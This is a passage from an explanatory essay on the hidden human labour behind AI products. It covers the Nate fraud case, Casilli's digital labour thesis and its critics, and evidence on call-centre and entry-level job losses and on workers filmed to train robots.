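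The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, has no size threshold and could expose hidden review, though it was written for other purposes. It requires whoever collects personal data to tell people who will receive it and whether it will leave the EU. AIView's annotators described watching families, couples and old people in the shops. If shoppers are recognisable in the clips, they have a right to know that the footage goes to Madagascar. But the right belongs to the shoppers, and a notice on the shop door would not raise the annotators' pay.

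### The Nate case

The clearest legal test of false automation claims so far is the US case against Albert Saniger, founder of Nate, a shopping app launched in 2018 and marketed as a "universal shopping cart" for online stores. In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced an indictment accusing Saniger of misleading investors about Nate's AI. According to Inside Retail's *Nate CEO charged with fraud, used human workers instead of AI*, the central allegation is that call-centre agents in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand and that the app's automation rate was "effectively zero".

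The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial markets regulator, filed a civil case against Saniger in April 2025. According to the SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025), he raised over $42 million through misleading statements about the company's use of AI. The law firm Quinn Emanuel calls the two actions perhaps the most aggressive government enforcement against "AI washing", the practice of overstating a product's use of AI.

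CBS News' *Former nate CEO who used human workers instead of AI* reports that, after a tropical storm hit the Philippines in October 2021, Nate opened a call centre in Romania to deal with the backlog. The indictment also alleges that Saniger had staff put investors' orders first so that they wouldn't notice the delay. A company could deceive a careful buyer in the same way, so an evaluator who wants to time a service should place orders under a name that the company doesn't know.

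Both cases began slowly. In July 2025, Holland & Knight (2025), another law firm, reported that the SEC had not yet managed to serve its complaint on Saniger, who was living in Spain. He pleaded not guilty in the criminal case in December 2025, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). The court released him on a $250,000 bond that lets him live in Spain, with travel restrictions. The allegations were still unproven at that point.

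Even a conviction would set only a limited precedent for the products Le Ludec studied. The alleged victims are investors, not customers, and the Filipino agents appear in the case only as evidence that the software didn't work. The allegation is also extreme, whereas AIView's software probably did some of the sorting, so the company could defend its description as optimistic.

A French shop that felt misled by such a description would more likely turn to the Consumer Code, whose ban on misleading commercial practices also protects business customers. It would have to show that the claim was likely to affect its decision to buy, and for that it would need figures that only the seller and the contractor have, especially how many clips people reviewed and how often they overruled the software.

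## Casilli's digital labour thesis, its critics and the evidence on jobs

Le Ludec's research on particular products belongs to a broader theory of digital labour, which Antonio Casilli set out in *En attendant les robots* (2019) and updated in the English edition, *Waiting for Robots* (2025). According to Lamoureux's (2025) review, *Antonio A. Casilli, Waiting for Robots*, Casilli defines digital labour as a process that turns work into tasks and data. For example, a delivery platform splits a courier's shift into single trips, which its software can assign, time and price. Each trip also leaves a record that may help train an AI system. Casilli thinks this process intensifies standardisation and outsourcing, two trends that began in the late nineteenth century.

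The theory also includes people who earn nothing. Casilli places app-based drivers and couriers, micro-workers and ordinary users of social networks on one continuum. In *The myth of automation*, an article based on an interview with Casilli, Arets gives the example of people who pick out traffic lights to prove to a website that they are human, which also teaches a machine what a traffic light looks like. Le Monde's *Sur Internet, nous travaillons tous* (2017) stated the idea most broadly, claiming that Silicon Valley has set everyone to work.

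On this view, the promise to replace workers mostly hides the fact that their work is moved elsewhere. A review in La Vie des idées (2020) cites the cash machine, where bank customers do part of the teller's old job themselves. Lamoureux mentions a newer example from the 2025 edition. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, he cut its staff from 7,500 to 1,000 and left content moderation to the users.

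Neither example shows that the amount of work stayed the same, because the cash machine counts out the notes itself and Twitter's users may check far fewer posts than the staff did.

In *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence*, Casilli (2025) also develops his preference for "hidden" over "invisible" work into a concept he calls "inconspicuous production". He draws on older theories of unrecognised labour, from housework to watching advertisements, and argues that every kind of job has hidden elements. Correcting an automatic transcript would presumably count as a hidden part of a doctor's job, even though the doctor is visible.

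### How Le Ludec's argument differs

Le Ludec accepts Casilli's three roles of data work and his claim about relocation. They have written several articles together, so some of Le Ludec's evidence is also Casilli's. The contrasts in this table come from comparing their texts, and neither author presents them as disagreements.

| | Casilli | Le Ludec |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whose activity counts | Gig workers, micro-workers and unpaid users | Mainly paid data workers |
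| Who organises it | Mainly platforms | Mainly outsourcing firms and their French clients |
| Typical contract | None, or one to three months | Permanent, in registered Malagasy firms |
| Whether AI replaces workers | No, executives cut jobs and blame AI | In part, going by the 2026 description of his book |
| Proposed remedy | Regulation, workers' own platforms, a basic income for data workers | Duties for companies at the top of the chain, recognition of expertise |

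The most important contrast is over contracts. In *Behind every algorithm*, Casilli writes about data workers worldwide and says they are not even offered permanent posts. Le Ludec and Cornet found that most of their respondents in registered companies had permanent posts but were still badly paid, so better contracts alone would not solve the problem in Madagascar.

Le Ludec's emphasis on qualifications hardly separates him from Casilli. In *Read My Interview About AI and Global Inequalities*, Casilli (2024) also asked people to stop calling these workers unskilled. Le Ludec adds more detail about hierarchy and blocked promotion.

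Casilli differs more from Le Ludec and Cornet in how he treats the colonial past. In *Digital Labor Studies Go Global*, he argues that comparing today's inequalities directly to slavery and colonisation overlooks what is new about them. He prefers "coloniality", a term for hierarchies that outlast colonial rule. Le Ludec and Cornet attribute a particular trade route to French-owned companies, tax-free zones and a shared language. Their account is easier to test, because a researcher can check who owns a contractor and who its clients are.

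### Whether unpaid activity is labour

Casilli's broad definition has been controversial from the start. He debated it with the sociologist Dominique Cardon in *Qu'est-ce que le Digital Labor ?* (2015). Lamoureux says the dispute was over whether users' activity is coerced or disinterested. If people post holiday photographs because they enjoy it, calling this labour seems to stretch the word too far.

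Casilli's main reply is that the activity produces value whatever the user's motive. Lamoureux lists three sources of this value in the book: users' ratings, the personal data that platforms sell, and the data that companies use to train AI. The comparison with housework supports Casilli's reply, because housework done out of affection is still work. But producing value is a weak test of whether an activity is work, since a pedestrian walking home also produces value if their route helps a phone company improve its map.

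According to Lamoureux, Casilli wants society to recognise and pay for digital labour collectively, and to treat data as a common good. He doesn't ask platforms to pay users by the click. People could support his proposal without settling what counts as work, since governments often tax companies for profiting from things nobody laboured to make.

The objection barely affects Le Ludec's critique, because an annotator who works shifts in an office for a monthly wage is clearly working. It is harder to say whether the diners who correct Automatik's canteen till are working, but the till depends on the annotators either way.

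The definition of labour affects Casilli's claim that AI will always depend on human labour. If every click, post and photograph is labour, the claim is almost certainly true, because models learn from things that people have made. The claim is more informative, but also more likely to be false, if "labour" means paid data work.

### Control and deskilling in ordinary workplaces

Juan Sebastián Carbonell, a French sociologist who has mainly studied the car industry, agrees that technology will not end work. In *Le futur du travail*, Carbonell (2022) writes that "automatic" machines often rely on an army of invisible workers. But he concentrates on what happens to employees when their workplace adopts a new technology. The technology often speeds up their work, reduces the skill they need or helps managers watch them.

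Carbonell's clearest example is self-service tills. He told Berthier (2024), in *Les IA déplacent le travail mais ne remplacent pas des emplois*, that shops have had them for about twenty years and still employ cashiers. Shops slowed their introduction because customers are bad at the cashier's job and hold up the queue. A cashier who supervises several tills loses the short breaks between customers and feels more like a security guard. Her labour is also hidden, even from customers a few metres away, who may think she is idling when she is watching for problems, some of which she can fix remotely without their noticing.

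In *Un taylorisme augmenté* (2025), Carbonell extends the argument to journalists, cancer doctors and translators. The title refers to Taylorism, which breaks work into simple, closely controlled steps. In *Le travail au temps de l'IA*, a review of the book, Jarrige explains that translators increasingly correct a machine's mistakes instead of translating. Jarrige presents Carbonell as extending Casilli's work. This seems right, because Casilli also asks how AI will degrade existing jobs, and Carbonell cites research on micro-workers by Casilli's team with approval.

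Casilli and Carbonell disagree more about employment itself. Lamoureux reads Casilli as fearing that formal, stable work will gradually disappear if nothing changes. Carbonell thinks wage labour remains the norm and exists alongside platform work. The registered companies in Madagascar are evidence for Carbonell's view, since they employ people in supervised offices to do work that a platform could have split among strangers.

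The evidence on the quality of work is mixed. According to Polytechnique Insights' *AI and the workplace*, a February 2026 study in Harvard Business Review found that employees who adopt AI handle more cases and take on new tasks, so their workload grows. That fits Carbonell's account of intensification. But economist J.C. Punongbayan's Straits Times article *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) cites research in which AI raised customer support workers' productivity by 15% and helped the less experienced most. A tool that helps beginners do better isn't simply degrading their work, although it may also make experienced staff easier to replace.

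Carbonell's argument does limit how much of AI's effect on work Le Ludec's fieldwork can explain, because far more people may have their jobs changed by AI than ever label data for it. The shoplifting detector both required annotators in Antananarivo and changed the work of shop staff, who had to deal with a stream of alerts. Le Ludec seems to accept the wider agenda, since the call for papers he wrote with Lomba and Vampo covers checkout and call-centre work.

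### The question of generative AI

Lamoureux asks whether micro-work will still grow now that systems such as ChatGPT seem to work without special training for each task. Casilli replies that generative AI still needs preparation, verification and impersonation. For example, language models need people to check how well they recognise foreign languages and regional accents.

Lamoureux accepts the reply, but it is stronger for some roles than for others. The book illustrates impersonation with the detection of shoplifters by security camera. This appears to be the AIView case, which involved no generative model and which the researchers studied largely before ChatGPT came out. It isn't evidence that people secretly write a chatbot's answers, and the speed and volume of the answers make that implausible. Casilli's argument about generative AI therefore rests on preparation and verification.

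### Call centres as a test of displacement

Le Ludec, Cornet and Casilli concluded in 2023 that commercial AI sends labour to the global South rather than displacing service jobs. Call centres are a good test of this because companies have long moved their work abroad and chatbots can now do part of it. If AI only relocated the work, jobs lost in rich countries would reappear in poorer ones, and the worldwide total would not need to fall.

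Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, from October 2026, puts the number of call center workers worldwide 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the latest eight were lower than a year earlier, and the most recent drop was the steepest.

The decline began in high-income countries, as expected if the work were being relocated, but middle-income countries have not gained enough jobs to offset it. Before ChatGPT, call-centre employment there rose and fell with other office and administrative jobs. It has since stalled or fallen while other white-collar work has kept growing, so a general slump can't explain the change. Some customers may now be helping themselves on company websites, which Casilli would count as relocation to unpaid users, but call-centre workers still lose their jobs as a result.

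Most of those who leave don't move up. Revelio Labs found that only 10.8% of the workers who changed jobs in middle-income countries moved into technical support, customer success, or software and data roles, where median pay was 7% to 13% higher. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay.

The Philippines seems to contradict this picture. Its contact-centre and business process industry added about 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing the total to 1.68 million. Ayeng (2026), in *AI remains helpful to contact centers*, attributes the total to the industry's association, which has a reason to sound confident. The total also includes people who do office work other than answering calls.

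Both sets of figures could still be right, because call-centre work could be moving to the Philippines while the worldwide total shrinks. AI may even help it to move. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labour more easily when language is less of a barrier. Punongbayan also points out that a growing industry can still lose jobs to AI, because firms may cut some posts while adding others and might have hired more without AI.

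The industry expects slower growth. Punongbayan reports that it had aimed to employ 2.5 million people by 2028 across all its IT and outsourcing services, and that its best case is now 2.14 million. He sees this partly as a correction of an overambitious target. Jack Madrid, the outgoing head of the IT and Business Process Association of the Philippines, which represents this wider sector, described a shift from expanding headcount towards AI skills and higher-value work, according to Newsbytes.PH's *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push* (2026).

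This evidence doesn't show how many jobs chatbots have removed, but the 2023 conclusion now looks wrong as a general statement about service work. The 2026 wording, that AI does not *only* replace work, fits the evidence much better.

### The missing young workers

In the United States, the clearest sign of displacement is in hiring. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, analysed payroll records for millions of workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 11% since November 2022, while in less exposed occupations it had grown by about 10%. Employment in the exposed group was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace.

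The gap comes mainly from companies hiring fewer young people, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that they have not shown that AI caused it. Part of the gap opened before ChatGPT, and it narrows when they account for education.

Casilli rejected the first version of the study in August 2025. *Young Workers Haven't Been Replaced by AI* argues that executives eliminate posts, rehire the same people as contractors and use AI as an excuse. The missing young workers would then be freelancers, whom payroll records don't capture. Casilli also objects to the study's use of conversations with the chatbot Claude as a guide to occupations, since someone who asks it for a translation may not be a translator. That is a reasonable objection to the finding about how people use AI, but the 19% gap is based on a different measure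 of exposure.

If companies had turned employees into freelancers, demand for freelance work in the same occupations should have held up, but the available evidence suggests that it fell. Policy Gradients' *The Bottom Rung* cites research on a large freelancing platform, where postings for writing and coding fell by 21% relative to manual jobs within months of ChatGPT's release. It also cites an analysis of corporate spending in which companies spent a smaller share of their budgets on freelancers as they used more AI. Some young people who would once have become programmers may now drive for an app, but they would have lost programming work and found a different kind.

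Other explanations remain possible. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) warn that attributing young workers' difficulties to AI alone could lead governments to choose the wrong remedies. Still, Casilli's hypothesis fits the freelance data less well than the simpler idea that AI now does some entry-level work.

### How permanent the dependence is

Casilli told Arets that data work will remain necessary for as long as people develop AI, because companies have to keep training their systems, adapting them to new customers and checking them for errors. He also said that the number of data workers, which he puts at roughly 150 million, is growing. But the World Bank estimate he mentions counts online gig workers of every kind, so an increase in that estimate wouldn't show that data work is growing.

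Developers can use less human labour in several ways. They can train a model on synthetic data, which another model or a simulation produces. They can have one model grade another's answers against written rules, a method known as AI feedback. Where a computer can verify answers, as one did with OpenAI's proof in Lean, they can train a model on thousands of problems without paying anyone to mark the answers.

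These methods still need people to choose the problems, write the rules and investigate failures, but they can greatly reduce the labour needed for each improvement. They work best where right and wrong answers are clear, and are less suited to ambiguous material such as shoppers' gestures.

According to Lamoureux, Casilli answers in the book that the most reliable data still come from users and annotators. He may be right, but companies could still need fewer annotators, because a small set of careful human examples can anchor a much larger synthetic one. Casilli's claim is therefore fairly safe in its weak form, that some people will always be involved, but much less certain in its stronger form, that AI will need a vast and poorly paid workforce indefinitely.

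Companies may also need workers with different skills. Casilli acknowledges that they have recruited specialists to train models since ChatGPT's release, but says these are very much a minority whom companies show off to impress investors. He doesn't say how many there are. His team mostly meets workers through micro-work platforms and outsourcing firms, so it could easily miss a doctor or mathematician hired directly by an AI company.

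The best recent evidence for Casilli's thesis comes from workers who are filmed to train robots. Guillaud (2026), in *Employés… à se remplacer*, describes a barber near Dallas who wears a vest with five cameras while he cuts hair. His customers pay him, and so does the company collecting the footage. One platform, Shift, reportedly pays more than 35,000 people in about fifteen countries for such recordings. In India, factory workers sew shoes and weld steel with smartphones strapped to their foreheads, sometimes without knowing what the footage is for.

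This is preparation, and it extends data work to trades that had little to do with AI a few years ago. The numbers are still modest. The 35,000 people involved, many of whom were already doing the job they film, amount to a little over half the number the Philippine industry added in a single year.

Other workers operate robots directly, such as the remote operators who control Avatar Robotics' robots in American warehouses. Many are contractors in Mexico, Colombia and the Philippines who earn $5 to $20 an hour. This resembles impersonation, but the company is open about using human operators. The operators do useful work that the robots cannot yet do alone, and they may lose their jobs once that changes.

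A nail technician who records her work made a similar point about the filming, saying that companies no longer need the person once they have captured the skill. AI could therefore keep depending on data workers even if each group of them is temporary, with barbers in camera vests replacing annotators of shop videos. That would support Casilli's prediction, but no particular worker would have a secure job.

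Even the demand for filmed work may not last. Nobody yet knows how much footage robots need, and companies such as World Labs are developing virtual environments where robots could train instead. Guillaud reports that Eidon AI, a start-up that specialised in data for robots, has already closed because its margins were too small.
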